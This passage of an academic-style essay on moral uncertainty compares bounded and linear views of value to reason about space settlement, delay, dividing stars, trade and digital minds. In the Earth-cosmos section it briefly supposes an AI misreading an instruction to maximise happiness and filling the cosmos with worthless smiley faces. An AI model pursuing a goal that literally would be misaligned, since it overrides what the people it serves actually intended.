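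The linear term does depend on pace, but the stakes per year are small. With p = 0.5, k = 1 and f = 0.1, a year's delay lowers the mixture's value by 10^-11. The three galaxies lost are an immense loss in absolute terms, but in *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) argues that what matters is the relative loss, which gives no reason for "a grand strategy of haste". A year's wait is worthwhile if it improves what civilisation achieves in each galaxy by just one part in five billion.

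Larger improvements justify very long waits. Raising the average use of stars from 10% to 11% of potential would make up for losing 9% of the galaxies, which is the loss from roughly 450 million years of delay. Neither p nor k affects this figure, because both the gain and the loss are in the linear term. So someone with a 1% credence in the linear view should accept the same wait as someone certain of it, provided that nothing outside the mixture depends on the date.

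The lives of people who already exist might depend on how long we delay. Bostrom estimated in 2026 that 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. Neither the linear nor the bounded term of the mixture counts these deaths against delay if the future ends up with the same total wellbeing. On a person-affecting view, which focuses on the interests of existing people, they are the main reason not to delay.

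*Astronomical Waste* already recognised this conflict. A total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed, but a person-affecting utilitarian must weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe kills everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom puts average remaining life at 40 years without superintelligence and about 1,400 years if it succeeds. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below about 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. When waiting can make the launch safer, the best delay in his basic model is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work makes slow progress.

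He leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work, so these figures don't contradict his earlier advice to total utilitarians. But they make it harder to act on the case for patience under the mixture. When a year's delay means a loss of only 10^-11, even a small credence in a person-affecting view could be enough to favour faster expansion. Justifying a higher risk of extinction would take a far larger credence, because both views in the mixture count against haste that raises that risk.

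## Dividing the stars between different values

A civilisation that settles the stars must also decide what to build around them. The two views may disagree about this, as they did when the bounded view counted only rich and varied lives and the linear view counted only the pleasure of happiness machines. But the civilisation can divide the stars, using some for rich lives and the rest for happiness machines.

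### The best split on the mixture

Suppose the civilisation is certain to reach all 10^22 stars. It gives x of them to rich lives, at the standard of common-sense utopia, and the rest to happiness machines, which are the best possible use of a star on the linear view. To make the conflict as sharp as possible, assume that rich lives are worth nothing on the linear view and happiness machines are worth nothing on the bounded view. Then

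V = (1−p) · x/(x + 0.25) + p·k · (10^22 − x)/10^22

Giving one more star to rich lives raises the bounded term by about (1−p) × 0.25/(x + 0.25)² and lowers the linear term by p·k/10^22. The gain shrinks as x grows, while the loss stays the same. The best split is therefore the one at which they are equal:

(x + 0.25)² = 0.25 × 10^22 × (1−p)/(p·k)

With p = 0.5 and k = 1, x is 5 × 10^10, so rich lives get 50 billion stars, about a tenth of an average galaxy and five parts in 10^12 of the total. Happiness machines get the rest. Each view falls only five parts in 10^12 short of its best outcome, so the mixture is worth almost exactly 1, compared with 0.5 if either project got every star.

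| Credence in the linear view (p) | Stars for rich lives | Share of all stars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5 × 10^9 | 5 × 10^-13 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 × 10^10 | 1.7 × 10^-12 |
| 0.5 | 5 × 10^10 | 5 × 10^-12 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 × 10^11 | 1.5 × 10^-11 |
| 0.01 | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^-11 |
| One in a million | 5 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^-9 |

Even someone who is almost certain of the bounded view should give rich lives only about a hundred of the 20 billion galaxies. Credence in the bounded view has little effect because it enters the formula through a square root, and because rich lives need few stars to come close to the upper limit on their value.

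For a person with equal credence in the two views, giving each project half the stars would lower the mixture's value from 1 to 0.75, because it would halve the linear value and add only five parts in 10^12 to the bounded value. An equal split is best only if p·k/(1−p) is about 10^-22.

Getting the split slightly wrong matters much more if rich lives get too few stars than if they get too many. With p = 0.5 and k = 1, the mixture is worth 0.90 if they get one star and 0.999 if they get a hundred. Giving them an average galaxy, ten times the best amount, lowers the mixture's value by less than 3 × 10^-11.

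The exchange rate can remove the compromise. If a small benefit near extinction is worth the same on both views, k is 4 × 10^22, and at p = 0.5 the formula gives rich lives no stars. If a small benefit is instead worth the same on both views when a common-sense utopia already exists, the formula gives rich lives exactly one star.

The shape of the bounded curve also matters more than credence does. At p = 0.5 and k = 1, rich lives would get about 24 stars if the curve is a hyperbolic tangent and about 10^14 if it is √r/(√r + 0.25), which levels off more slowly. Even 10^14 is only about one in every hundred million stars.

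### The Earth-cosmos binary

Baum and Owe (2022) propose such a division in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*. They imagine a genie that can do anything physically possible but cannot reason about morality. If people asked it to maximise wellbeing, it might replace them with beings who are better at experiencing wellbeing. Baum and Owe would instead preserve Earth and its surroundings for humans and other existing life, and convert the rest of the reachable cosmos into whatever has the most moral value.

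Their main reason is that neither side gives up much. The preserve could include the whole Milky Way, which they estimate has 10^11 to 10^12 stars, and still leave almost everything else for conversion. They credit Bostrom with a similar 2014 proposal to keep the Milky Way for Earth's life and turn nearly all the other galaxies into matter that produces as much pleasure as possible.

They also see the binary as a hedge. If an AI misunderstood an instruction to maximise happiness and filled the cosmos with worthless smiley faces, life on Earth would still continue as long as the boundary held. The proposal might also prevent a war between people who want to build such powerful technology and people who fear it would replace them.

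On the mixture with p = 0.5 and k = 1, Bostrom's boundary is close to the best one. A preserve of 10^12 stars would lower the linear value by 10^-10, while a preserve that stopped at the edge of the solar system would lower the mixture by 0.1. But this result assumes that people could settle the preserve's other stars, and that flourishing there counts as much as flourishing here. Baum and Owe want to protect Earth largely because of what already lives on it. Someone who shares that concern would gain little from a larger preserve, and would object to replacing life on Earth even if 50 billion other stars were full of rich lives.

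Baum and Owe consider the objection that Earth should be converted too. If it is better to turn a desert into a forest than to preserve the desert, then perhaps what matters is how good a place can become. They partly sympathize with this argument and describe their own case as strong but not definitive. On the linear view, however, sparing the solar system means giving up only one star in 10^22, so a very small credence in preservation is enough to justify it unless k is enormous.

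Compromise is harder with people who think the whole cosmos should stay as it is. They may value natural processes even where nothing lives, so the loss could grow with every star converted. Baum and Owe reject this position because Earth seems far more valuable than any lifeless planet we know of. They also doubt that existing life and the new beings should share the same places, since Earth would then hardly be preserved.

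The same problem could recur during the conversion. If an AI discovered better uses for matter as it spread outwards, it would have to decide whether to replace what it had built earlier. Baum and Owe suggest drawing another boundary and leaving the earlier region alone, which would produce concentric zones.

### Stratified utopia

Nardo's essay *Stratified Utopia* begins with such zones. It distinguishes mundane values, such as raising children or protecting a sacred site, from exotic values, such as maximising total wellbeing. A modest amount of nearby resources can satisfy the mundane values, while the exotic values are best served by as many resources as possible, wherever they are. Nardo therefore imagines the cosmos as a set of shells. The innermost shell is our own world with atrocities such as factory farming and extreme poverty removed. People in the shells further out live for centuries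 or inhabit virtual worlds, and the outermost shells contain matter arranged for purposes we might not understand.

The mixture produces a similar result if a person gives credence to more than one bounded view. Suppose she divides her credence equally among the linear view and three bounded views, one for each of the curves used above, and each of the four views values a different project. If every exchange rate is 1, the bounded views' projects receive about 24, 50 billion and 10^14 stars, and the linear view's project receives the rest.

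Nardo finds it fair to give exotic values 99% of the cosmos, because mundane values could be 99% satisfied with the remaining 1%. On the illustrative curve, about 25 stars would be enough for that. The remaining 1% contains 200 million galaxies, which is far more than necessary, but reserving it for mundane values lowers the mixture by only 0.005 at p = 0.5 and k = 1.

Nardo also argues that in the best future, nobody should have to mourn something lost. This counts against dividing the cosmos by time instead of space. If the first million years went to mundane values and everything afterwards to exotic values, someone would eventually have to tell the people on Earth that their share of time had ended.

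Nardo thinks this outcome is desirable but unlikely, and multiplies four rough probabilities to reach an estimate of 5%:

- Resources go to whoever values them most (75%).
- Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the division happens (50%).
- They still call for different resources at that point (45%).
- The division lasts (30%).

One reader objected that the essay works backwards from an appealing future to arguments for it, and Nardo agreed that the criticism was fair. The same reader pointed out that one person's utopia can be terrible by another's standards. Someone who sees wild nature as a place of horrific suffering might want to abolish it, while someone else might regard a world managed entirely by AI as torture. Nardo replied that people who worry about suffering in nature usually care about its scale, and so would care more about distant galaxies than about Earth.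 But Nardo had no good answer for someone who specifically wants there to be no suffering on Earth, and accepted that two religions might want the same holy site.

Nardo also suggests that mundane values might change if people thought about them for long enough. If people who now care about their families and home towns came to want as much flourishing as possible, a small preserve would no longer satisfy them. The mixture's split also depends on a small share being enough, because it gives rich lives few stars only if their value levels off.

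### When groups own the stars

Both proposals describe what a single decision-maker might do, but many groups might control the stars. On the linear view, f is then the sum of each group's share of the stars multiplied by how well it uses them. If one group uses 10% of the stars perfectly, another uses 30% a tenth as well as possible, and the rest achieve nothing, f is 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13.

*Beyond Existential Risk* uses this point to argue that the future could have almost any value between zero and the best, even if the best use of a star is thousands of times better than any ordinary use. This is because some groups might choose the best use while others don't, and individuals might also divide their own resources between selfish aims, good moral aims and mistaken ones.

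On the bounded view, who owns the stars matters much less, because a billionth of them is almost as good as all of them. A small group could therefore bring the future close to the ceiling on its own if it uses its stars well and no other group produces suffering.

A rule for allocating stars is therefore a use choice, as long as civilisation reaches cosmic scale under every rule considered. The linear term usually decides which rule is best. At p = 0.5 and k = 1, moving 1% of the stars from a group that wastes them to one that uses them perfectly adds 0.005 to the mixture, and almost all of that gain comes from the linear term. The bounded term matters if a rule might exclude everyone who would create anything good. It also matters if disagreement over the rule could start a war that destroys civilisation, which would make the decision a survival choice.

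### Rules for claiming stars

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that the first allocation of star systems could be permanent if they are much easier to defend than to conquer. The first owners might later sell their stars or give them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the original one. The first allocation could happen soon after a rapid advance in AI. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every other reachable galaxy.

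A first-come rule would give nearly everything to the groups with the most power when settlement begins. An auction would favour whoever was richest then. Forethought also considers a more principled procedure, but warns that the principles behind it might be mistaken.

One such procedure would give everyone alive an equal share. With eight billion people, each would receive about 1.25 × 10^12 stars, or two and a half galaxies. One person could provide the 50 billion stars that rich lives receive in the best split and keep 96% of her share. On the linear view, however, equal shares are only as good as the owners' choices are on average. If one person in a thousand used her stars perfectly and everyone else wasted theirs, f would be 0.001. An auction would be ten times as good as equal shares if those people owned 1% of the world's wealth, and a tenth as good if they owned 0.01%.

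Since nobody knows which rule would work best, another option is to forbid claims for now. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests several approaches, including outright bans and requiring many countries to approve each claim. A restriction could also take effect only when, for example, the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Forethought thinks a new space law could include a clause making claims outside the solar system conditional on international agreement, and that the clause might meet little resistance today because few governments expect such claims soon.

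Forethought also recommends that major new laws expire unless legislators renew them. Its example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Intelsat began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

A ban would sacrifice very little value on the linear view, because by Ord's figures a 20-year wait puts only about four galaxies in a billion out of reach.

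But waiting could also make agreement harder. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) argues that some deals benefit everyone only while the future is uncertain. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before lightning strikes, but not afterwards. Similarly, countries might all agree to share the stars while they don't know which of them will lead in AI, but a country that knew it had won would have less reason to agree. Even under a ban on claims, countries could agree on how to divide the stars long before anyone was permitted to settle them.

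### What people would do with a vast fortune

Some argue that the allocation rule matters less than it seems, because almost anyone who owned a galaxy would use most of it for moral purposes. The benefit people get from spending on themselves falls quickly as they become richer, while the importance they attach to moral aims may fall slowly or not at all. Economists call such preferences quasilinear.

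For example, suppose a person's satisfaction is

U = ln(x) + y/1,000

where x is the number of stars she uses for herself and y is the number she uses for moral aims. Another star for herself adds about 1/x, and another for moral aims adds 1/1,000. She should therefore keep 1,000 stars and give away the rest. If she started with an equal share of 1.25 × 10^12 stars, she would give away all but about one part in a billion. Even if her moral motive were a million times weaker, she would still give away more than 99.9%. The calculation works in the same way as the best split on the mixture, with her self-interest in the place of the bounded view.

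Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* accepts that most cosmic resources would probably go to whichever preferences level off most slowly, but points out that these may not be moral preferences. Someone might want to live as long as possible, make endless copies of herself, or collect galaxies as a hobby. Competition for status could also use up unlimited resources, because even though each person's wish to be the richest would level off once she succeeded, everyone else would still be trying to overtake her.

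The behaviour of today's billionaires is weak evidence against the argument. Forethought estimates that they own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Forethought acknowledges that donations make up a larger share of their spending, perhaps 20–50%, because they reinvest most of their income. The comparison is also limited because even a billionaire is extremely poor next to someone who owns two galaxies.

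A more serious objection is that people's moral aims may be mistaken. A person could sincerely devote nearly all her stars to doing good and fill them with temples to a god who doesn't exist. Better advice from AI might correct factual errors, but people could still refuse to change their values or reach different conclusions after careful thought. Forethought observes that even two classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If the best use of a star is far better than the alternatives, each would consider the other's galaxies mostly wasted.

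The quasilinear argument is much more reassuring on the bounded view than on the linear view. If eight billion people each own more than a trillion stars, a single owner with good values is enough to bring the future close to the bounded view's ceiling, provided nobody produces anything bad. On the linear view, the future's value is high only if people with good values control a large share of the stars.

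### How trade could help, and what could block it

People with good values might increase their share through trade. In Forethought's example, most people hold common-sense moral views and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, the utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy, and both groups get a future that is almost as good as possible by their own standards. This split is close to the best one under a mixture of the linear and bounded views, but it comes from trade between people who may each be certain of their own view, not from averaging or bargaining between views within one person's mind.

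Forethought expects advanced AI to make such exchanges easier, because it could find good deals with little effort and enforce contracts between groups that don't trust each other. Some deals might not require dividing the stars. For example, people who value only pleasure and people who value mainly wisdom could create a society of beings who are both blissful and wise.

But trade helps much less when both sides have linear values. Each side wants as many stars as possible, and the best use of a star on one view is probably almost worthless on the other. Similar values can make the problem worse. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but believe in different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than from one with Bob, because no act of worship can honour both gods.

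How much trade raises f therefore depends on how many people have linear preferences of any kind. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in N is altruistic, altruists will make up about ten in N of the people with roughly linear preferences. Suppose one person in a hundred is an altruist with the correct linear view, and everyone starts with an equal share. If easily satisfied people trade away almost all their distant stars for secure control of nearby ones, the altruists' share could rise from 1% to about 10%. On the mixture with p = 0.5 and k = 1, that is a gain of 0.045. Forethought considers it plausible that great wealth or long reflection would give many more people linear preferences, which would make the gain smaller.

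Threats could undo these gains. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her some of his stars. He loses resources if he gives in, and the animals suffer if he refuses and she carries out the threat. Forethought suggests that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if no threat were carried out. It also doubts that a legal system could easily prevent this, because defining which threats to prohibit is hard.

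Concentrated power is another obstacle, because people with good values can trade only if they have something to offer. Forethought hopes that trade could work even if only one person in a million would come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. That would be about 8,000 people today. But if a thousand people chosen at random controlled everything, there would be only about a 0.1% chance that any of them would be in this group.

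Even if power is widely shared, a majority could use it to stop minorities from pursuing what they value. Forethought compares this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which restrict something a minority values highly and most people don't. A similar ban on rich lives would do little harm on the bounded view if it exempted a single galaxy, but the same exemption from a ban on happiness machines would save only one 20-billionth of their value on the linear view.

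## Vast futures that the bounded view still tells apart

Several of the results so far hold only if nobody produces anything bad. More generally, the calculations treat every civilisation of cosmic scale as saturated, so that all of them have almost the same value on the bounded view. On some bounded views they are not all saturated, and the linear term may then no longer decide a use choice.

### Bads counted separately from goods

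Suppose that a future contains g solar systems' worth of goods, such as flourishing lives, and b solar systems' worth of bads, such as lives of suffering. One unit of bads cancels one unit of goods on the linear view. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two ways for a bounded view to combine them. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the curve:

value = B(g − b)

Separate aggregation applies the curve to the goods and to the bads, and only then subtracts:

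value = B(g) − B(b)

This version is symmetric, so the floor lies as far below extinction as the ceiling lies above it.

The two methods can rank the same futures differently. One of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples compares a future with 10 units of goods and 1 of bads to a future with 5 units of goods and no bads. On the illustrative curve, joint aggregation gives the first future B(9) = 0.97 and the second B(5) = 0.95, so the first is better. Separate aggregation gives the first future only 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18 and the second still 0.95, so the second is much better.

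At cosmic scale, the value of the goods can't rise above the ceiling, but a very small share of bads can cancel most of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a civilisation that fills all 10^22 stars and devotes one part in 10^22, or one solar system's worth, to bads. If common-sense utopia is more than halfway to the ceiling, an equal amount of bads is more than halfway to the floor, so the civilisation loses more than half its value. On the illustrative curve, it loses 80%. The same fraction of the world's wealth today, which they put at $400 trillion, would be about four millionths of a cent.

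Bads can therefore reverse the comparison between civilisations at 2% and 20% of potential. Suppose the civilisation at 20% devotes one part in 10^20 of the affectable universe to bads, which is 100 stars, and the civilisation at 2% contains none. On separate aggregation, the bads subtract B(100) = 0.9975 from the first civilisation's value and leave only 0.0025. The second is still worth almost exactly 1. On the linear view, 100 stars are negligible, and the first civilisation is better by 0.18. The mixture favours it only if

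p·k/(1−p) > 0.9975/0.18, or about 5.5

At k = 1, the credence p in the linear view must be above about 0.85. At p = 0.1, k must be above about 50.

| Bads in the civilisation at 20% (solar systems' worth) | Its value on the bounded view | Credence needed to prefer it to a clean 2%, at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | almost 1 | any |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.85 |
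| 10^18 | almost 0 | 0.85 |

Most of the loss comes from the first solar system of bads, and adding more makes little difference. If both civilisations contained 100 stars of bads, each would be worth 0.0025 on the bounded view, so the linear term would again determine which is better.

Bads also weaken the bounded view's case for survival. In the choice between a guaranteed 30% and an even chance of 80% or extinction, someone with k = 1 should gamble only if p, their credence in the linear view, is above 0.83. But if both surviving civilisations would contain 100 stars of bads, extinction would reduce value by only 0.0025 on the bounded view, and a p of just over 0.01 would be enough to justify the gamble.

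Moorhouse and MacAskill find separate aggregation more natural than joint aggregation, but they think any meaningful floor on disvalue is implausible. A world with 100 stars of suffering and nothing good is worth −0.9975 on the symmetric view. Filling every other star with suffering would lower that value by only 0.0025, while adding one common-sense utopia would raise it by 0.8, so on this view doing both would be better than doing neither.

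Removing the floor makes the bounded term even larger. If every solar system's worth of bads subtracts 0.8 without limit, 100 of them subtract 80, and the civilisation at 20% is better on the mixture only if p is above about 0.998 at k = 1. But this result is very sensitive to the normalisation. Pairwise comparison, which equates the two views on the badness of suffering, gives k = 8 × 10^21, and the linear term then outweighs the bounded one at almost any credence.

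### Goods and bads that offset each other

On joint aggregation, the civilisation at 20% of its potential is still saturated, because subtracting 100 from 2 × 10^21 changes almost nothing. Even if the bads amounted to 19% of potential, the remaining 1% would be 10^20 solar systems' worth. The linear term would decide nearly every choice between civilisations with surpluses this large.

Moorhouse and MacAskill object that joint aggregation leads to what they call scale-tipping. Suppose a future contains a million galaxies of goods and a million galaxies of bads that exactly cancel out. On joint aggregation, this future is worth 0, the same as extinction. Adding a common-sense utopia around one star raises its value to 0.8. It seems very strange that one star could make so much difference when the million galaxies of bads are still there.

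The sharp change near zero also matters in gambles. Suppose a civilisation can either guarantee a surplus of goods worth 1% of potential or take an even chance of a surplus of 40% or a deficit of 1%. All three outcomes are vast. With a symmetric floor, the guarantee is worth 1 on the bounded view and the gamble is worth 0, because its two outcomes are worth 1 and −1. On the linear view, the gamble is worth 0.185 more than the guarantee, so at k = 1 it is better on the mixture only if p is above about 0.84. Under joint aggregation, cosmic futures are therefore nearly equal in value on the bounded view only if they all lie well on the same side of zero.

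### Freedom, justice and the treatment of digital minds

On a bounded view, value may also depend on things that don't increase with size. Forethought suggests that the value of a future might be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A population of happy, free clones would then fall well short of the ideal because it lacked diversity, and a varied population of contented drones would fall short because it lacked autonomy.

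A simple version of such a view multiplies the illustrative curve by a quality score, q, between 0 and 1:

B = q·r/(r + 0.25)

A few dozen solar systems' worth of flourishing brings the second factor close to 1, but further expansion does not raise q. A civilisation that settles every star system but has q = 0.3 is worth 0.3, less than half as much as a common-sense utopia with q = 1 around a single star.

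Forethought expects that any digital minds would probably far outnumber biological people, so their treatment could have a very large effect on q. Humans might own them as they own software today. Forethought points out that owning them could be wrong even if they enjoyed their lives and wanted to do their work, and that shutting them down might amount to death on an enormous scale.

Suppose that 99 in every 100 beings are digital, and that q is the share of beings who are free. If a civilisation owns its digital minds, q is 0.01 and it achieves 20% of potential. If it frees them, q is 1 and it achieves 15%. Freeing them is better by 0.99 on the bounded view and worse by 0.05 on the linear view. At k = 1, owning them is better on the mixture only if p, the weight on the linear view, is above about 0.95.

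Giving digital minds full rights could also be a mistake on some views. Forethought notes that their numbers could grow so quickly that they would soon have most of the votes. On a view that gives special importance to human values, this might mean losing almost everything worthwhile. Two people who both think value is bounded could therefore give the same civilisation opposite scores.

Whether size can make up for a lack of freedom depends on how the view counts freedom. If free lives are goods that add up, one free galaxy provides almost all the possible value even if nobody else is free. If the view counts the share of people who are free, one free galaxy out of 20 billion makes almost no difference, and enslaving the people of 100 stars hardly matters either. But if each enslaved life counts as a separate bad, enslaving those people could cancel most of the future's value.

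A bounded view of this kind also gives a reason to take the Strong World Government case at face value. If the loss of diversity and freedom lowers q by 5%, it lowers the future's value on the bounded view however many stars people settle, and the government is worse on both views.

The comparison between work on survival and work on flourishing changes too. With an 80% chance of survival, f = 0.1, p = 0.5 and k = 1, survival was worth 0.55 per unit of probability. If surviving civilisations have an average q of 0.5, that falls to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30. A unit of q is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Raising q by one point, by making future societies freer or fairer, is then worth more than raising the chance of survival by one point, mostly because of the bounded view.

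### A ceiling on the value of the whole universe

A view about shares or averages must also specify whose lives it covers. Average utilitarianism, on which a world is as good as the average welfare of everyone in it, includes past animals and distant aliens. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that these background populations can make such a view rank outcomes as if value added up.

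Suppose that M beings with average welfare z exist whatever we do, and that we can add n people with average welfare w. The average then changes by

n·(w − z)/(n + M)

If M is much larger than n, the denominator hardly depends on n, so adding twice as many people has almost twice the effect. In the limit, average utilitarianism ranks populations the same way as critical-level utilitarianism, which adds up the amount by which each person's welfare exceeds a fixed critical level. Here that level is z, the average welfare of the background population.

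In one of Tarsney and Thomas's cases, ten billion people exist, each with welfare 1. We can either raise their welfare to 2 or create many new people with welfare 1.5. If nobody else exists, an average utilitarian should help the existing people, however many new people we could create. But if we could create a trillion, then by their formula a background of about 3.4 billion beings with welfare 0 is enough to make creating the new people better.

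The same convergence provably holds for variable value views, which multiply a measure based on average welfare by a function of population size that levels off.

The illustrative curve gives a similar result for a bounded view that adds up wellbeing across the universe. Let a be the amount of good elsewhere, as a multiple of the best feasible human future. If we apply the curve to everything in the universe and then rescale it so that human extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, a human future with share f is worth

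B ≈ f·(1 + a)/(f + a)

provided that there is at least a galaxy or so of good elsewhere. When a is large, this is almost exactly f.

| Good elsewhere (a) | Bounded value at 2% | Bounded value at 20% | Guaranteed 30%, or an even chance of 80% or extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | almost 1 | almost 1 | Guarantee |
| 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.96 | Guarantee |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.33 | Guarantee, narrowly |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.216 | Gamble |
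| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.200 | Gamble |

The bounded view favours the gamble once a is above 1.2. If the universe has a thousand times as much good elsewhere, B equals f to within about 0.1%, so at k = 1 the mixture is close to f whatever the value of p. The bounded term then values use choices almost exactly as the linear view does, and gives survival no more protection. Even someone with no credence in the linear view should then risk extinction for the chance of 80%.

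The size of the background population in practice depends on which choices we consider. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that about 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, and about 5 × 10^20 vertebrates in the last 500 million years. One of their illustrations compares avoiding an existential catastrophe, which would allow 10^17 future people to exist with welfare 2, with raising the welfare of ten billion people now alive from 1 to 1.5. For an average utilitarian, avoiding the catastrophe is about twice as valuable as raising welfare if there is no background population. With 10^20 background beings at welfare 0, it is about 40 million times as valuable, which is within about 0.1% of the ratio on the additive view.

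Past animals are too few to have the same effect when the human future is cosmic. If every reachable star supported a common-sense utopia, 10^33 people would be alive at any one time. Tarsney and Thomas find close agreement on every measure they consider only when the background is much larger than the future population, so in the cosmic case this agreement requires vast civilisations elsewhere. Forethought thinks these very likely exist, because the universe is probably far larger than the part we can observe and may be infinite. But nobody has detected any, and anyone who doubts they exist should give less weight to the linear approximation.

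Even if average utilitarianism becomes additive, it need not favour a large human future. Adding people improves the average only if they are better off than the background population. Tarsney and Thomas think small animals may have average welfare slightly below zero, which would make the view resemble total utilitarianism. If most of the background population is aliens in advanced civilisations, the average could be very high or very low. If those aliens are better off than humans would be, then on this view adding a galaxy of happy humans lowers the value of the universe, and adding two galaxies lowers it by about twice as much.

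Tarsney and Thomas also leave open how these views should deal with risk. Their theorems are about ranking outcomes, so they apply most directly to choices between guaranteed futures. The preference for the gamble in the table also requires assuming that people should maximise expected value.

Someone could try to avoid these results by ignoring everything outside her causal future, the part of the universe that her actions can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better. It can also set people with identical values against each other. Suppose Ann and Ben are both average utilitarians who ignore the past. Ann must first choose whether one person lives now with welfare 0 or later with welfare −1. Ben must then choose whether three people live with welfare 5 or one lives with welfare 6.

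If Ann chooses the person who lives now, Ben ignores that person and creates one life at 6, for an average of 3 by Ann's calculation. If she chooses the later, worse life, Ben includes it in his average and creates the three lives at 5, for an average of 3.5. Ann therefore chooses the worse life. Both would have preferred the life at 0 followed by the three lives at 5, but they can't reach that outcome if each follows the view they share.

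### A ceiling on humanity's own difference

The bounded view used in most of the calculations puts the ceiling on the difference humanity makes, so aliens have no effect on it. The main objection to this approach is that it violates stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of goodness and more likely to reach at least one. Russell notes in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance* that decision theorists widely accept a principle of this kind.

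*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where aversion to risk in the difference one makes conflicts with the principle. The numbers in the case can stand for solar systems' worth of flourishing. Suppose a coin flip determines whether aliens create 10 units of good or none, and humanity has two options.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Good created by aliens | 10 | 0 |
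| Total if humanity takes option A | 20 | 10 |
| Total if humanity takes option B | 10 | 20 + x |

If x is above zero, option B is better for the universe. Both options have a 50% chance of a total of 10, but otherwise the total is 20 with option A and more than 20 with option B. The difference humanity makes, however, is 10 for certain with option A, and either 0 or 20 + x with option B. On the illustrative curve, option A is worth 0.98. Option B is worth less than 0.5 however large x is, because it has only a 50% chance of a value that cannot exceed 1. On this view, option A is therefore better even if option B offers a 50% chance of filling every reachable galaxy.

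Greaves and colleagues also show that people who are each cautious about the difference they make can produce a worse result together, and the same could happen with civilisations. Suppose that two equally large civilisations, in separate parts of the universe, must each choose between a guaranteed 30% of their potential and an even chance of 80% or extinction, and that exactly one of the gambles would succeed. With a ceiling on its own difference, each civilisation chooses the guaranteed 30%, and together they achieve 60% of one civilisation's potential. If both had gambled, they would certainly have achieved 80%.

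Greaves and colleagues argue only that this kind of caution can't express pure benevolence, the desire for the world to be better. They don't conclude that it is always morally wrong. A person might still think, for example, that humanity has a special responsibility for its own survival. But if the bounded view is supposed to measure how good the future is from an impartial perspective, the objection is a strong reason to give the view less credence.

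Moving some of that credence to a ceiling on the whole universe would have almost the same effect as moving it to the linear view. Suppose someone gives 0.1 to the linear view, 0.4 to a universe-wide ceiling and 0.5 to a ceiling on humanity's difference, with k = 1 for every pair of views. If there is a lot of good elsewhere, she should act almost as if p were 0.5.

### The condition for saturation

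If humanity's own difference has a low ceiling and every option leads to a vast amount of good, the value of a future on the bounded view is approximately

B ≈ q − b/(b + 0.25)

where q is the quality score and b is the amount of bads, counted separately. If the view aggregates goods and bads jointly, the second part disappears as long as the goods exceed the bads by a wide margin. The bounded term drops out of a choice if B is the same for every option, which happens when the options do not differ in quality or in bads.

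Small differences in B need not change the decision. When the two views disagree, the linear term prevails if

(1−p) × (difference in B) < p·k × (difference in f)

With p = 0.1 and k = 1, a civilisation at 20% of potential is better than one at 2% unless it scores at least 0.02 lower on the bounded view. If the two have the same quality score and the civilisation at 2% has no bads, the one at 20% can contain at most about 0.005 solar systems' worth of bads to remain better, or one part in 2 × 10^24 of the affectable universe. For a gamble, B and f are averages over the possible outcomes, so a 2% chance that the civilisation at 20% loses all freedom is also enough to make the one at 2% the better choice, if that loss would reduce q from 1 to 0.

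## The same choices settled by votes or bargains

Averaging the two views requires an exchange rate, k, and some philosophers doubt that any exchange rate is correct. Comparisons between theories seem arbitrary to Gustafsson because moral theories don't usually include a rule for converting their units of value into those of other theories. If he is right, a person who is unsure between the bounded and linear views needs another way to decide.

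The gamble over cosmic shares, which the mixture almost always favours, is a useful test. It offers an even chance of 80% or 5% of potential instead of a guaranteed 30%. The gamble is worse than the guarantee by about 1.8 × 10^-22 on the bounded view and better by 0.125 on the linear view.

### Acting on the more credible view

Under My Favourite Theory, a person takes the guarantee if her credence in the linear view, p, is below 0.5 and the gamble if it is above. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) proposes ranking options by the credence-weighted median of their values. This has the same result here, because with only two views the median is always the value given by the view she finds more credible.

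The obvious objection is that far more is at stake on the linear view. Gustafsson replies that this assumes a common scale. But *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2019) points out that stakes can also be compared within a single view. In this sense, a choice has high stakes for a view if it matters more than a typical choice does on that view. On the bounded view, the gamble over cosmic shares matters almost 3 × 10^21 times less than an even chance of extinction. On the linear view, it matters nearly as much as an even chance of losing the guaranteed 30%. My Favourite Theory ignores this difference too, even though measuring it requires no exchange rate between the views.

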